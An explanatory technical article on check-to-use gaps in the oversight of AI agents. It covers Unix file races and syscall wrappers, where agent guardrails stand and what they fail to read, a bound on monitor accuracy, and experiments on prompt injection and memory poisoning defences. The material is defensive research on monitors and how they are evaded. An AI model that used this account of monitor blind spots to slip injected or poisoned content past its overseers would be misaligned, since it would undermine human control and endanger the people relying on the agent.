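# Time-of-Check to Time-of-Use Gaps in the Oversight of AI Agents

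## What a check-to-use gap is and how an AI agent works

A check-to-use gap is any difference between what a system approved and what it then acts on. The system examines something at one moment, the check time, and acts on it at a later moment, the use time. The time between them is the window. If the thing changes during the window, the approval no longer covers it. Security engineers call this problem TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use", and operating-system researchers were already describing it in the 1970s. The problem is acute for AI agents because an agent works in many small steps with checks at only some of them, and much of what it relies on (files, web pages, records, messages) can change without the agent doing anything.

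### The Unix file race

The textbook case comes from Unix, the operating system whose design Linux follows. Some Unix programs run with an administrator's powers even when an ordinary user starts them, because part of their job requires those powers. Suppose such a program has to save data in a file that the user names. It can write to any file on the machine, but it should write only to files that the user is allowed to change. So it first calls access() to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, whether the user has permission to write to the file, and then calls open() to open it. Between the two calls, somebody can make the same name lead to a different file. The program then opens a file that was never checked, and the kernel allows this because the program has an administrator's powers.

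The name is the weak point because the kernel looks it up again every time a program uses it. To find /tmp/report, the kernel starts at the top directory, finds the entry "tmp", and then finds the entry "report" inside it. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) contrasts path names with file descriptors, the other way a Unix program can refer to a file. A descriptor is a number that the kernel gives the program when it opens a file. It refers to that file from then on, and another process cannot redirect it to a different file, as it could with a name. The flaw is therefore possible when both of a program's requests use the name. It cannot arise when both use a descriptor, or when the first request turns the name into the descriptor that the second one uses.

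Bishop and Dilger also separated two conditions that must both hold for a gap to be exploitable. The program has to leave an interval between check and use, and an untrusted user has to be able to change the object during it. For the second condition, they prove by induction on the length of the path that an untrusted user can redirect a whole path name during the interval exactly when such a user can redirect at least one of its parts. With /tmp/report, control over either the entry "tmp" or the entry "report" is enough. Code with an obvious interval is harmless if it only touches places that no untrusted user can alter. Reading the source code can therefore establish only the first condition. Bishop and Dilger designed their analysis tool to list suspicious intervals, and left a human to work out who could write where on each machine.

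The object can change in two ways. The name can come to refer to a different object, or the contents can change while the name still refers to the same one. A change in contents doesn't matter to a program that overwrites the file, but it is enough to cause harm when a program reads the file and relies on it. Agents spend much of their time reading, so both kinds of change matter for them.

In *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems*, Wei and Pu identified 224 pairs of file-system calls that can form such a race, so the problem is not confined to one badly designed function.

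### The classic remedies

One remedy is for the program to open the file once and use the descriptor it receives for every later check and write, so that it checks and uses the same file. Another process with write permission can still change the file's contents, so a program that depends on them needs its own copy.

A programmer can also combine the check and the use into one indivisible operation. Linux man-pages' *access(2)* advises against calling access() before open() and suggests that the program temporarily take on the user's identity and call open() directly. The kernel then checks the user's permission as it opens the file, so the program needs no separate check. Linux man-pages' *open(2)* gives a smaller example, in which a program marks an open file so that other programs it starts don't inherit it. If the program opens the file in one call and sets the marker in another, a second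 thread may start a new program between the two calls, and that program inherits the open file. Setting the marker in the open() call removes the interval.

When the check and the use can't be combined into a single operation, a lock can sometimes keep others from accessing the object until both are done. MITRE's *CWE-367*, the TOCTOU entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, recommends taking the lock before the check. If the lock comes after the check, the object may already have changed, and the lock would then preserve a state that the check did not approve.

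The remaining option is to accept that the object may change and attach a condition to the action, which the system tests at the moment of use. A web server, for example, can label each version of a document with a tag, and a client that saves an edited copy can send the tag of the version it started from. http.dev's *If-Match* describes two clients that fetch the same document and edit it separately. The first save succeeds, but the server refuses the second with an error because the tag no longer matches. This prevents the second save from overwriting the first, an accident that the HTTP specification edited by Fielding calls the "lost update" problem. Processors do the same with an instruction called compare-and-swap, which writes a new value to a memory location only if the location still holds the value the program expects.

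The system that holds the data has to perform the test and the write as one operation. If a client fetches the current tag, compares it with its own and then sends an unconditional save, the data can still change between the fetch and the save. A version condition also stops the action after any change, even a corrected typo, and somebody then has to look again and retry.

Speed is not on this list, although MITRE suggests shortening the time between check and use when programmers can neither make the operation indivisible nor avoid sharing the object. MITRE adds that this "will not fix the problem".

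An October 2025 failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, illustrates a check-to-use gap with no attacker involved. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the fault to the automation that keeps a database service's network addresses up to date. Several copies of a program apply successive plans, and each copy checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in place. On October 19, while one copy was unusually delayed, another applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its outdated one, because its check was out of date and was not part of the transaction that made each write. The clean-up deleted that plan too, so the service's main address no longer pointed to any server. Engineers had to repair the records by hand, and customers saw elevated database errors for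 nearly three hours.

### Monitors that read changeable memory

In the file race, the same program checks and acts, whereas oversight usually splits the two roles. A monitor is an automated check that can allow, block or flag what another program is about to do. Vendors of AI products often call it a guardrail. The closest historical precedent is software that watched system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel to open a file, send data or start another program.

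In the 1990s and 2000s, many security tools, including almost all commercial anti-virus systems, put a layer of code called a wrapper around system calls, as Watson (2013) recounted in a Cambridge lecture. The wrapper checked a call's arguments, such as a file name, against a policy, then allowed or refused the call. On a diagram this resembles a reference monitor, an ideal from 1972: a checkpoint that is tamper-proof, is small enough to analyse, and provides complete mediation, meaning that every action passes through it. Watson objected that the diagram has "no time axis". The file name was stored in the memory of the program being monitored, and it could change after the wrapper read it and before the kernel read it again a moment later. Watson had already concluded, in Light Blue Touchpaper's *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), that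 wrappers were a bad idea and that security frameworks inside the kernel should be used instead.

Linux now has two mechanisms that make opposite trade-offs. A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs when a system call comes in. It receives the call's number and raw argument values, but it cannot follow a pointer, which is a value that gives the location of data in memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* gives this restriction as the reason that filters are immune to TOCTOU attacks. However, a file name reaches the kernel as a pointer, so the filter cannot tell which file the call refers to.

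Seccomp user notification supplies the missing information. The kernel suspends the call and notifies a separate process, the supervisor, which can read the program's memory, find the file name and send an answer. If the answer is "continue", the kernel resumes the original call with the arguments then in memory, which may have changed since the supervisor read them. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* says the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions". It accepts "continue" only where another protection would stop the call if its arguments became unsafe.

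It is safer for the supervisor to copy the file name into its own memory, use that copy both to make its decision and to open the file, and then hand the resulting descriptor to the program, so that the program's own call never runs. The kernel developers recommend copying the arguments before making any decision, but this closes the gap only if the action also uses the copy. If the supervisor checks a copy and then answers "continue", the program's original call runs, and its arguments may no longer match what the supervisor approved.

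The program may abandon its suspended call and reuse the memory for something else, so the supervisor must also ask the kernel whether the call is still waiting, after reading the memory and before using what it read. This is a simple case of pre-execution validation, which means checking again, immediately before an action, that what the decision relied on is still true.

### One step of an agent

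An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by using tools, such as a mail program, a database or a payment service. The model itself only turns a prompt into an output. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, builds its prompts, runs its tools and stores its memory.

For example, a manager might write to an AI agent in a company's accounts office, asking it to pay a supplier's invoice if the amount is under 600 dollars. The invoice in the company's records is for 540 dollars.

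Before passing the manager's message to the model, the harness combines it with the company's standing instructions, earlier messages, memories from previous sessions (perhaps a note on how this supplier prefers to receive payment), documents, and descriptions of the available tools. This is called context assembly, and it produces the assembled prompt, the complete text the model receives for one step. The model processes the prompt and produces a tool call, a request for the harness to run a program or service, in this case to look up the invoice. The step ends when the harness runs the look-up and gets back a tool result, which here is the text of the invoice, with its amount, date and bank account.

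The harness then assembles a new prompt that also contains the tool call and its result. The model compares 540 with the limit and produces a second tool call, to pay the account on the invoice. Depending on the set-up, the harness runs the payment at once or shows it to the manager for approval. The payment service returns a confirmation, which the harness puts into a third prompt, and the model reports that the job is done. One sentence from the manager has led to three model calls, each with a different prompt, and two tool calls.

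A check can stand at any of these places:

| Where the check stands | What it covers in the invoice case | What can still change or arrive afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| On the user's message, on arrival | The manager's sentence | Everything that the harness adds |
| On a memory or document, when the harness stores it | The note about the supplier | Later edits, and the other text that surrounds the note in the prompt |
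| On a tool, when the company installs it | The description of the payment tool | New versions of the tool |
| On the assembled prompt, just before the model call | Instructions, message, note and tool descriptions; from the second step, the invoice as well | The model's output, and the records outside the prompt |
| Inside the model, through an activation probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical state) | The model's processing of that same prompt | The rest of the output, and the records outside the prompt |
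| On the tool call, before the harness runs it | A payment of 540 dollars to a given account | The invoice record, and the way the service interprets the request |
| With a person who approves the action | Whatever the approval screen displays | Anything that changes while the person decides or before the harness acts |
| In the service that carries out the action | The payment as the service understands it | Little or nothing, if the service tests and pays in one operation |
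| On the tool result, before the next prompt | The text of the invoice | The invoice record, and the rest of the next prompt |

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) applied the Unix concept to agents. It defines the problem as an agent reading or validating the state of something in one step and acting on it in a later one, when the environment has changed in between. In the accounts office, the look-up is the check and the payment is the use. The paper also introduces a set of test tasks, TOCTOU-Bench, and sorts the possible defences into three stages: the user's prompt, the agent's planning, and the tool calls.

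Traditional defences, as Lilienthal and Hong point out, assume fixed code that follows a definite path, but an agent puts together a new sequence of tool calls for each request. A scanner like Bishop and Dilger's looks for two lines of source code. In the agent, the comparison of 540 with 600 may happen only as the model processes its prompt, where such a scanner cannot find it. The window is also longer than in Unix, because it includes the time the model takes to read the result and choose the next action, and any wait for a manager to approve the payment.

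### Three kinds of mismatch

What the agent acts on can differ from what a check approved for three separate reasons, and the cures are not interchangeable.

The object may have changed. MITRE defines TOCTOU as this case, in which a resource's state changes between the check and the use in a way that invalidates the check. For example, the supplier corrects the invoice from 540 to 640 dollars just after the look-up, and the agent pays 540 dollars on an invoice that no longer meets the manager's condition. Alternatively, the payment tool accepts a supplier's name in place of an account number, and someone edits the supplier's record between the check and the payment. The name then leads to a different account, just as a path name can lead to a different file.

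The object may have been incomplete when the monitor checked it. Suppose the only monitor examines the manager's message, which is harmless and reaches the model unaltered. The model also receives the stored note, the tool descriptions and, from the second step, the invoice. Any of these may contain a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions hidden in material that an agent reads and meant to redirect it. The attacker does not have to act quickly or at a particular moment. The nearest category in the weakness catalogue is early validation, which MITRE describes as checking input before applying protective steps that modify it, so that dangerous input can arise after the check. The fit is loose because this category concerns cleaning and converting the input itself, whereas context assembly puts new material around an unchanged input.

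The object may also be complete and unchanged, but the checker and the component that acts on it read it differently. Suppose the invoice gives the amount as "1.250". A monitor that takes the dot for a decimal point reads $1.25, which is under the limit. The payment service then pays out $1,250 because it uses the dot to separate thousands, as some countries do. This is called an interpretation conflict, which MITRE D3FEND's *Interpretation Conflict* defines as one product handling inputs or steps differently from another and acting incorrectly as a result. According to the copy of MITRE's entry in CVEfeed's *CWE-436* (2006), it is usually found in firewalls, proxies and anti-virus software. The entry cites the example of network intrusion detection, where operating systems handled unusual packets so differently that a detector could not reliably recognise certain attacks.

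Only a changed object is strictly a race, where the outcome depends on the order of independent events. A message that lacks the invoice lacks it on every run, and two number formats disagree regardless of timing. Such faults should be easier to reproduce in testing than a race, but locks and version numbers do not fix them. A version condition on the manager's message would correctly confirm that the message had not changed, but this would not reveal the fault. An incomplete object has to be checked at a point where it is complete. To prevent conflicting readings, the checker and the component that acts must use the same interpretation. For instance, one program could convert the amount into a number once, and the monitor and the payment service could both use that number.

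## Checks made before the prompt is complete

Several agent toolkits screen the user's message when it arrives, before the harness assembles the rest of the prompt. Even if the monitor classifies the message correctly, it may have checked very little of the text the model will act on.

### What the harness adds

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the order in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assembles a prompt. The system message comes first, followed by the tool descriptions and the general instructions for the model. Codex then adds a description of the agent's permissions, any instructions from a configuration file, the user's standing instructions (collected from several places), and a note of the current folder and command shell. The user's new message comes last.

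OpenAI's server supplies the system message after Codex has sent its request. A monitor on the user's machine could therefore read everything that Codex sends and still miss part of the prompt.

Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulated session with the coding agent Claude Code, gives representative sizes for each part of the prompt in tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. About 7,850 tokens load before the user types anything: 4,200 of core instructions, 1,800 of project conventions, 680 of the agent's notes from earlier sessions, and smaller amounts for the environment, tool names, skills and personal preferences. The user's request to fix an authentication bug takes up 45 tokens. Another 8,170 tokens then come from four source files the agent reads, its search of the code, and two sets of rules that the harness adds because they apply to those files. By the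 time the model writes its first analysis, the user's message makes up about 0.3% of the prompt.

A check on the message when it arrives does not cover the rest of the prompt. A reviewer can check the vendor's fixed instructions once and rely on that review until the vendor changes them. Notes and project files can change between sessions, so an earlier review may be out of date. Source files enter the prompt only when the model retrieves them, so a check made when the message arrives cannot cover them.

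The prompt also grows with every tool call, and a single user message can lead to hundreds of calls. In Codex, each new prompt repeats the old one exactly and adds new text at the end.

That stops being true when the conversation approaches the model's length limit. The harness then replaces the old turns with something shorter, which developers call compaction. This puts text that no monitor has read in place of text that a monitor may have approved. Claude Code substitutes a summary, which the simulation assumes to be 12% as long as the original. Anthropic points out that rules loaded for particular files are summarized too. If an accounts agent worked this way, a rule such as "phone the supplier before paying a new account" might survive only as a paraphrase, or not at all. Claude Code also re-reads up to five of the files it has used, choosing the most recently modified. A file that has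 changed since the agent first read it would return in its new form.

Codex uses a different compaction method, which is harder to monitor. OpenAI's server returns a shortened list of items to replace the conversation, and one of them is encrypted. Bolin describes this item as preserving the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. A company that runs its own monitor can't read the encrypted item, so after compaction it can't check the whole prompt, wherever it places the monitor.

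Delegation has a similar effect. In Anthropic's simulation, the user sends a 40-token message asking for research, and the model writes a 120-token assignment for a helper agent. The helper reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result. A monitor on the main agent's prompt can read the result but not the files, and a monitor on the user's messages can read neither.

### Different portions of the same text

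Even when a monitor receives the right text, it may not read all of it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) puts the usual input limit of guard models at 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. The fifteen prompt-injection detectors that Liu (2026) tested in *Passing the Test You Trained On* have limits between 512 and 2,048 tokens. Some monitors split a longer text into pieces, and others cut off whatever doesn't fit. A monitor that kept only the first 2,048 tokens of Anthropic's example prompt would read about half of the core instructions and never reach the user's message.

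Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, measured this loss in a monitor that compares new text with a small set of labelled examples. One of its components reads only the first 256 tokens. In one test, the monitor judged whether a passage supported an answer, and each input gave the passage first, then the question and the answer. In 61% to 66% of inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens long, and in every longer input, the question began after the cut-off, so the component scored the answer without receiving it.

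Besides truncating long inputs, that component did little better than chance on short inputs that fitted completely, and removing the limit did not help. On a different task, recognising harmful content, it still performed well on long prompts, because the harmful subject ran through the whole text and the opening was about as informative as the middle or the end. How much truncation hurts detection therefore depends on where the harmful text is. A prompt injection may be one sentence in the middle of a long document, which a monitor that reads only the opening would miss.

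*HaloGuard 1.0* avoids truncation by dividing the input into overlapping segments and classifying each one separately. The monitor flags the whole input if it classifies any segment as unsafe. In the paper's example, a 10,000-token input takes about four passes instead of one. The monitor can also miss violations that depend on text in different segments. If the manager's 600-dollar limit is in the first segment and the invoice is in the fifth, no segment contains both, so the monitor never compares them.

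The model sometimes receives less text than the monitor checked. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's notes, whichever comes first, and after compaction it keeps only the beginning of a long skill file. A reviewer may have approved the complete file because of a restriction near the end, which the model never receives. The monitor should therefore check the text that the harness has prepared for the model rather than the original file.

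### What current guardrails receive

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, input guardrails run only on the initial user input. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the guide to the JavaScript version, adds that they run only if their agent is the first in the workflow. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the same restriction and says that output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output.

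This matters when one agent hands a conversation to another. Suppose a reception agent answers the manager and passes payment requests, along with the conversation so far, to a payments agent. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* records that version 0.6.0 packed this history into one message by default and that version 0.7.0 made the packing optional. An input guardrail on the payments agent doesn't check the history in either format, because input guardrails run only for the first agent. If a developer attached the strictest guardrail to the payments agent, which seems the natural place for it, the guardrail would never run on these requests.

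By default, the toolkit runs the guardrail in parallel with the agent so that the user doesn't have to wait for the check. OpenAI warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time the guardrail blocks the request. In the accounts office, the agent could look up the invoice and pay it while the guardrail was still examining the manager's message, and the block would come too late to stop the payment. A fix listed in NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1* stops tools from running in streamed sessions, but only once the toolkit knows that an input guardrail has tripped.

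Developers can instead choose blocking mode by setting the option runInParallel to false. The guardrail then finishes before the model starts, so a blocked request uses no model tokens and runs no tools. OpenAI recommends this mode when the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high. Blocking mode changes only the timing of the check. The guardrail still reads the same initial input, so it still can't detect an injection in the invoice.

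To check anything later, developers have to add tool guardrails, which run before and after a tool call. These cover functions that developers define, but not OpenAI's hosted tools or the built-in tools that run shell commands, control a computer or edit files. According to OpenAI's Japanese-language guide, they also don't cover handoffs between agents.

The Python library Pydantic AI Harness sets a similar boundary but makes parallel checks safer. According to Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the model may start work while an input guardrail is still running, but no tool runs until the guardrail has passed the input. A late block therefore wastes some tokens, but it cannot come after a tool has already made a payment. The guardrail also runs after any component that rewrites the user's prompt, so it checks the rewritten version.

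The input guardrail checks the user's prompt only on the first model request of a run, and it treats any conversation history the application supplies as trusted. It doesn't check reminders or plans other components add to the request, and tool results need a separate guardrail. When the user attaches an image, the guardrail receives a text rendering of the prompt, while the model receives the image itself.

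NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library provides a separate check for each source of material. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* lists input rails, which run when the user's message arrives, retrieval rails, which run on documents after the system fetches them, and execution rails, which run before and after an action. It also lists dialog rails, which steer the conversation, and output rails, which check the model's response. A company that used all of these could check the manager's message, the stored invoice and the payment request as each appeared. However, *Guardrail Types* describes input and output rails as the most common, and a company that installs only those two leaves retrieved documents and tool results unchecked.

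NVIDIA also warns of a race among the checks. Input rails can run in parallel, and some alter the message, for example by masking personal data. Another rail may read the message before or after the change, depending on timing. NVIDIA advises running such rails one after another.

None of NVIDIA's five categories of rail checks the assembled prompt as a whole. Each rail checks only part of the material, which leaves open how much a good monitor can infer from that part.

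### The limit on a partial view

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, states a limit on the balanced accuracy of any monitor, however capable. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmless runs that the monitor approves and the share of harmful runs that it blocks. A monitor that approves everything scores 50%, because it gets every harmless run right and every harmful run wrong. Tossing a coin also scores 50%.

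Let P0 be the probability distribution of what the monitor receives in harmless runs, and let P1 be the same for harmful runs. Their total-variation distance, TV(P0, P1), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P0 and P1 give to any one set of possible inputs. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common.

Now let A be the set of inputs that the monitor approves. It approves a share P0(A) of harmless runs and blocks a share 1 − P1(A) of harmful ones. Therefore:

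balanced accuracy = ½ [P0(A) + 1 − P1(A)]

= ½ + ½ [P0(A) − P1(A)]

≤ ½ + ½ TV(P0, P1)

The last step holds because P0(A) − P1(A) is the difference for one set, and TV is the largest difference over all sets. A monitor reaches the limit if it approves exactly those inputs that are more likely in harmless runs. Randomness doesn't help, because the score of a monitor that decides partly by chance is an average of the scores of deterministic monitors. The inequality is a classical result, as Xu acknowledges.

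Suppose a monitor reads only the manager's message, and the harmful runs are those in which somebody has hidden instructions in the invoice. If this happens equally often whatever the manager writes, the messages have the same distribution in harmful and harmless runs, so TV is 0 and the ceiling is 50%. Whichever messages the monitor blocks, it blocks the same share of both kinds of run.

Suppose instead that 10% of the harmful runs have messages containing wording that never occurs in a harmless run, while the messages in the other 90% look just like harmless ones. TV is then 0.1 and the ceiling is ½ + 0.05, or 55%. The best monitor blocks messages with that wording and approves everything else. It judges all the harmless runs and 10% of the harmful ones correctly, for an average accuracy of 55%.

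The same inequality implies that the share of harmful runs a monitor catches cannot exceed its false positive rate plus TV. With TV at 0.1, a monitor that blocks 1% of harmless runs can catch at most 11% of harmful ones.

In practice, TV may be slightly above zero even when the harm enters later. For example, a request to browse unfamiliar websites probably leads to more injections than a request to open the company's own records. The message then gives some indication of the risk, but a monitor that acts on it will also block harmless requests of the same type.

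Shortening the text can't raise the ceiling. Any set of truncated or summarised texts is as probable as the set of all the full texts that produce them, so any difference in probability between harmless and harmful runs already existed in the full texts. If shortening removes the part where the runs differed, TV falls.

Two parts that are uninformative separately can also be decisive when checked together. Suppose that a company pays suppliers A and B equally often, and that a run is harmful when the manager names one supplier and the agent retrieves the other's invoice. In both harmless and harmful runs, the manager's message names A half the time and the invoice comes from A half the time. A check on either the message or the invoice alone therefore has a TV of 0. A monitor that receives both has a TV of 1, because the suppliers differ in every harmful run and in no harmless run.

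Real monitors can fall well below this upper bound. Xu tested nine language models on a related problem, deciding from a single exchange whether a reply had leaked another customer's data. In one version TV was exactly 0, and the models scored at chance, as they had to. In another version TV was 1, because the leaked value was obviously of the wrong kind, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program got every case right, but the models averaged 60.9%. Adding one sentence that asked whether the value was of the right kind raised the average for seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same sentence made no real difference when TV was 0. A monitor therefore needs guidance on what to compare as well as the relevant material.

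Xu asked models to make up for missing material by imagining the second run that they would need for a comparison. They scored 50.4%, and the value they imagined matched the real one 1.2% of the time. The proof rules out a better result when TV is 0, because whatever a monitor imagines comes from the input it already has. Developers also cannot count on a monitor to report that it lacks the evidence. When Xu let the models answer that they could not verify a case, they gave that answer in only 12.6% of the undecidable cases.

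### The case for checking early

A check on the message is still useful. If a user openly asks for something harmful, the evidence is in the message, and a monitor can stop the request before the harness has retrieved a document or run a tool. The check also takes little compute. In Anthropic's simulated session, the monitor would read 45 tokens, compared with about 16,000 for the prompt behind the first analysis. However, the check has to run in blocking mode to prevent all work on a harmful request.

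Another advantage of an early verdict is that later material cannot influence it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrail models on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five Wikipedia extracts attached. The extracts were harmless and did not change what the user was asking for. The verdict still changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. The rate varied considerably between models. Meta's Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict in 24% of cases, and about nine in ten of those changes were from right to wrong.

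Length doesn't seem to explain much of this. A single extract changed many verdicts, and further extracts changed few more. She and her colleagues also tried giving the models more effort for reasoning and telling them about the added context, but both helped only marginally. Length does become a problem in much longer texts, where *LongGuard* (2026) found that 15 guardrails detected less unsafe content as the context grew.

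The experiment used only harmless documents, so it measured how extra text worsens a monitor's performance but not how the text can help it detect an attack. When the invoice contains a prompt injection, a monitor has to read the invoice to find it. A system can get both benefits by checking the message alone on arrival and checking again when the prompt is complete, without letting the second check overturn a block from the first. This causes more false positives, because a harmless request now has to pass two checks.

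## Memories and documents checked when stored and read later

An agent may use a memory weeks after a monitor approved it, and for a different task. Suppose that in March the manager tells the accounts agent which bank account a supplier uses, and the agent saves the number. In June the manager asks it to pay an invoice that lists no account, so the agent uses the saved number. If the supplier changed banks in May, the money goes to the wrong account, even though the monitor was right to approve the memory in March.

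### From storage to prompt

When an agent saves something, the model usually writes a short note in its own words, and a monitor may check the note then. The harness computes an embedding for the note, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and adds it to an index. The harness may occasionally summarise old notes or merge notes on the same subject. When a new request arrives, the harness finds the notes whose embeddings are closest to the request's and inserts the best few into the prompt. Company documents go through a similar process, usually as passages cut from the original. Similarity depends on subject and wording, so a note can rank first regardless of its age or origin.

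A memory may already be wrong when it is stored. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) examined 391 memories and found 78 that the conversation history contradicted or did not support. A verifier that read only the passages each memory cited admitted 84.6% of those 78. Giving the verifier more history and a more detailed check lowered this to 76.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How an approved memory becomes unsafe

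A note's text can change after the check if somebody edits it or the harness merges it with another note. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) describes a simulated back office built to test memory defences. Its harness merges notes on the same topic every five sessions and keeps the newest value, so an account number from an email can replace the one the user gave unless something prevents it.

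The same text can also have a different effect in a new task. A note to handle urgent requests first is sensible until someone sends a fraudulent request marked urgent, and a monitor that checked the note when it was stored could not have seen that request.

Notes that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. One note might exempt invoices under 600 dollars from a phone call to confirm them, and another might record a new account for the supplier. Together they lead the agent to pay invoices under 600 dollars into an account that nobody has confirmed.

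Finally, the fact can change while the note stays the same, as the supplier's account did in May. When an attacker deliberately poisons memory with a harmful item, a monitor can look for signs such as an odd instruction or an untrusted source. A stale account number is harder to spot because it looks normal and came from the manager.

No single defence covers all of these failures:

| Defence | What it can catch | What it misses |
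|---|---|---|
| Check on each item at writing | Items that are openly harmful or false from the start | Later edits, new tasks, combinations, facts that go stale |
| Check on each item at retrieval | Harmful edits since storage; a bad fit with the current task, if the monitor also reads the request | Combinations; stale facts, unless the item carries a date or status |
| Check on the retrieved items together | Combinations, and items that conflict with the rest | An item with nothing to compare it with; a majority that is wrong |
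| Origin and trust labels | Payments that rest on untrusted items, alone or combined | Stale facts from a trusted source |
| Hash of the approved version | Any edit since approval | Everything that happens without an edit |
| Expiry date | Items older than the limit | Facts that change before the limit |
| Quarantine or rollback | Any of these failures, once somebody suspects it | Harm done before then |

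### Screening items one at a time

In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) compared screening at storage with screening at recall in the same memory system. They ran 360 poisoning attacks of six types and measured how often the agent's answer was unaffected by the planted memory. This happened in 40% of cases without screening, 85% when a language model screened items before storage, 82.2% when one screened retrieved items, and 88.6% with both.

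Using both screens stopped fewer attacks than their separate results would suggest. Without any screen, 60% of the attacks worked. On its own, the storage screen let through a quarter of those attacks, and the recall screen let through about 30%. If their misses were independent, about 4% of all attacks would have worked against the two together, but 11.4% did. The screens therefore miss many of the same attacks, perhaps because both prompt a language model with much the same question about the same text.

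*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of which attacks remain. The researchers tested ten models on 1,227 cases, in which the harm lay in a single record, was spread over several plausible records, or stayed inactive until a particular kind of task came up. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the poisoned memory changed the agent's behaviour as the attacker intended, and the accuracy on tasks without poisoning.

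| Defence | Single harmful record | Harm spread over several records | Record that waits for a task | Accuracy without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 94.4 |
| Consistency check at writing | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 93.7 |
| Ranking by source reliability at retrieval | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| Both of these, with an anomaly filter | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 93.8 |

Checking a record when it is written works well if the record is harmful by itself, but works several times worse if the harm depends on other records or a later task. Ranking records by source does little except against attacks split into several parts, where it works better than the check at writing, probably because such an attack fails if any part is missing from the prompt.

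These defences lowered accuracy by less than one point, but a badly chosen defence can lower it much more. Gao and colleagues also tried a standard perplexity filter, which removes text to which a language model assigns low probability. The filter reduced accuracy on clean tasks to 61.3% and barely reduced the attacks' overall success.

Accuracy scores can also fail to show how much harmless material a defence withholds. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on five long conversations that contained no attacks, asking 255 questions about them and repeating each run three times. A model that screened whole conversation turns before storage blocked 0.4% of them. When the same model screened retrieved memories, it dropped 2.2% of them, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. An audit of 50 dropped memories found that the content justified dropping only two.

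Accuracy did not measurably fall, because most of the dropped memories were not needed for the answer, though the experiment could have missed a decline of two or three points. A missing memory is more likely to matter for an accounts agent, which has to ask or guess if the monitor withholds the only note with the supplier's account.

Bhowmik attributes the difference partly to the input each check received. The storage check received the whole turn and the speaker's name, whereas the retrieval check received a short extracted note, without its source or the question. Adding the source and the question might reduce the errors, but Bhowmik did not test this.

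### Comparing the retrieved items with each other

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checks an agent's memories against one another. For each request, the system retrieves several memories, four in most of the experiments. It has the model reason separately from each memory to an action, reduces each line of reasoning to a sequence of entities and relations, and scores how far each sequence departs from the rest. It discards memories that score above a threshold and stores the rejected reasoning as a "lesson". Before the agent acts, the system compares its plan with similar lessons.

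The A-MemGuard paper tests the defence on an agent that works with health records, using two models and two retrieval methods. Without a defence, the attack succeeded every time in all four combinations. With A-MemGuard, success at the retrieval stage fell to about 2% or less, but the attack still achieved its final aim in 36% of cases in two combinations, and in 13% and 6% in the others. When there was no attack, the defence's effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 11.7 points to a gain of 14.1 across the health-records task and a question-answering task.

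A-MemGuard needs several relevant memories, most of them sound. In one test setup, retrieving eight memories instead of two cut the attack's final success rate from 42% to 4%. But an agent may have only one note about a bank account. *MemForm* (2026), which adapted A-MemGuard for another benchmark, had to skip the comparison when the input was a single record, because consensus is undefined for one record.

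One alternative is to compare the agent's answer with the answer the model gives without access to its memory. *SMSR* (2026) tested such a check on questions about an invented company's policies, and only 3.8% of attacks succeeded. The check worked because the model knew nothing about the company, so the attacker's answer always stood out. Genuine information that the model has only in memory, such as an account number, would also stand out.

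A consensus may also fail to reveal a harmful combination. Because A-MemGuard reasons from each memory separately, the exemption from the phone call and the new account number might each lead to an ordinary plan. To find the problem, a monitor has to read both notes together with the payment request. Stale notes can also make the correct answer the outlier, as when three old notes give the supplier's former account and one recent note gives the new one.

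### Recording origin and version

A harness can record where each item came from and restrict the actions untrusted items can trigger, so that it doesn't have to judge their content. Motwani's experiment is unusually similar to the accounts office. Across 60 sessions, a simulated user asks an agent to pay invoices, prepare drafts and send reports for twenty invented companies. The user states some of the details, and others appear only in outside documents, which also contain 30 planted items per run. Motwani ran six current models under three conditions.

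With no defence, the share of planted items that went on to trigger a wrong action ranged from 2% for the most resistant model to 93% for the least. Much of the difference came from how readily each model saved what it read.

Next, the harness labelled each note as trusted or untrusted and showed the labels to the model. This reduced the attacks' success rate to 0–1% for four models, but only to 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama 4 Maverick.

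In the third condition, the harness enforced the labels. An untrusted note could not start a payment until the user had been shown the source of the value and confirmed it. On five of the models, no planted item succeeded. On Llama, about 5% did, all because the simulated user, who approved one bad request in ten, had confirmed them. The planted texts were fixed templates, so an attacker who adapted to the defence might do better.

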